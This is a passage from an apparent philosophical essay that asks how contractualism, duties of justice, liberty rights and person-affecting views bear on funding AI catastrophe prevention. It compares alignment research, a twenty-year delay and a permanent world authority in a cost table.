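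Suppose one programme would lower everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a million, and another would cure 100 people who will otherwise certainly die. The AI programme would save 8,200 people in expectation. But it would improve each person's chance of survival by only one in a million, while the cure would save each patient from certain death. A contractualist who compares individual claims one at a time will choose the patients, even though she agrees the AI programme is good.

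The contrast is weaker with malaria nets, because most children who receive one would have survived without it. If a net lowers a child's risk of death by one in 500, her claim is still 2,000 times stronger than anyone's claim to the AI programme. But if the AI programme lowered everyone's risk by one percentage point, each person's claim to it would be stronger than the child's claim to the net. A contractualist could therefore give priority to a large government programme but not to a small donation. The donor might answer that her money is part of a large programme, and it isn't obvious whether we should assess the donation or the programme.

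Justice may also require people to help the present poor first. Thorstad cites Chiara Cordelli's work on duties to repair past wrongs. If a country owes compensation to people it has exploited, it can't refuse to pay because the money would do more good elsewhere, just as a debtor can't give her creditor's money to a better cause. But the debt is limited, and once the country has paid it, it may spend the rest of its budget on preventing catastrophe, which would also protect the people it wronged.

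How firmly such duties hold may depend on how much good we give up by honoring them. Thorstad cites Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents for each life saved in expectation. It is hard to insist on a cause that saves a life for $5,000 if another saves one for 14 cents. If future risks make prevention much less valuable than such estimates suggest, other duties can more easily take priority.

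Liberty can limit what governments may do even when the danger is great. In the world-government case, the loss of freedom counts as a 5% fall in the future's value. Someone who believes people have a right to political freedom may reject the idea that enough safety can justify taking it away. She might accept emergency powers to prevent near-certain extinction but refuse permanent authoritarian rule to remove a risk of 1%.

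### Which measures cost little on every theory

To call a measure a safe choice, we need to know how much we would give up by choosing it on each theory, as well as whether it is good on each theory. If the person-affecting view is true and the donor in the earlier example gives everything to prevention, she achieves only half of what she could have. Her donation does some good, but it isn't a safe choice by that view's standards.

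The table applies this test to alignment research, a twenty-year worldwide delay in building superintelligence, and a permanent world authority with strong powers to enforce safety rules.

| View | Alignment research | Twenty-year delay | Strong world authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Low cost, unless it leads to near misses or harmful lock-in | Low cost if it ends and the time makes AI safer | High cost if it makes a long future worse |
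| Views that count only existing people | Money that could save lives now | High cost if AI would have extended many lives | High cost unless the danger is large and near |
| Suffering-focused views | Low cost if it guards against near misses | Probably low cost | Very high cost if cruel rulers gain control |
| Contractualism and justice to the poor | Low cost if stronger claims come first | High cost if it delays cures for the poor | Depends on who bears the burdens and who has a say |
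| Rights to liberty | Low cost | Depends on how governments enforce it | High cost, perhaps unacceptable |

Alignment research comes closest to passing. On most of these views, its main drawback is that it uses money and talent that could go elsewhere, and a society can limit this drawback by also funding health care and aid. It passes less easily when a donor must choose one cause or when researchers build systems that obey whoever controls them.

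A twenty-year delay seems to lose little value on the total view, because twenty years is a tiny part of a long future. But it could be very bad for existing people. By the rough check applied earlier to Bostrom's question of timing, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 15 percentage points to make up for the deaths that superintelligence might have prevented. Enforcing the delay everywhere might also require some of the powers that make a world authority dangerous.

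A permanent world authority is the hardest to justify on all these views, but governments could try to make it temporary. Suppose the 1% danger lasts only this century, and the future would otherwise be worth 100, spread evenly over 10,000 centuries. An authority that dissolved after one century would reduce that century's value by 5%, or 0.0005, and prevent an expected loss of 1. On the total view, it would do far more good than harm. Existing people would still have worse lives under it, and those who believe in a right to political freedom would still object. Even on the total view, it would do more harm than good in expectation if there were more than about a one in five chance that it would refuse to dissolve and make the rest of the future 5% worse.
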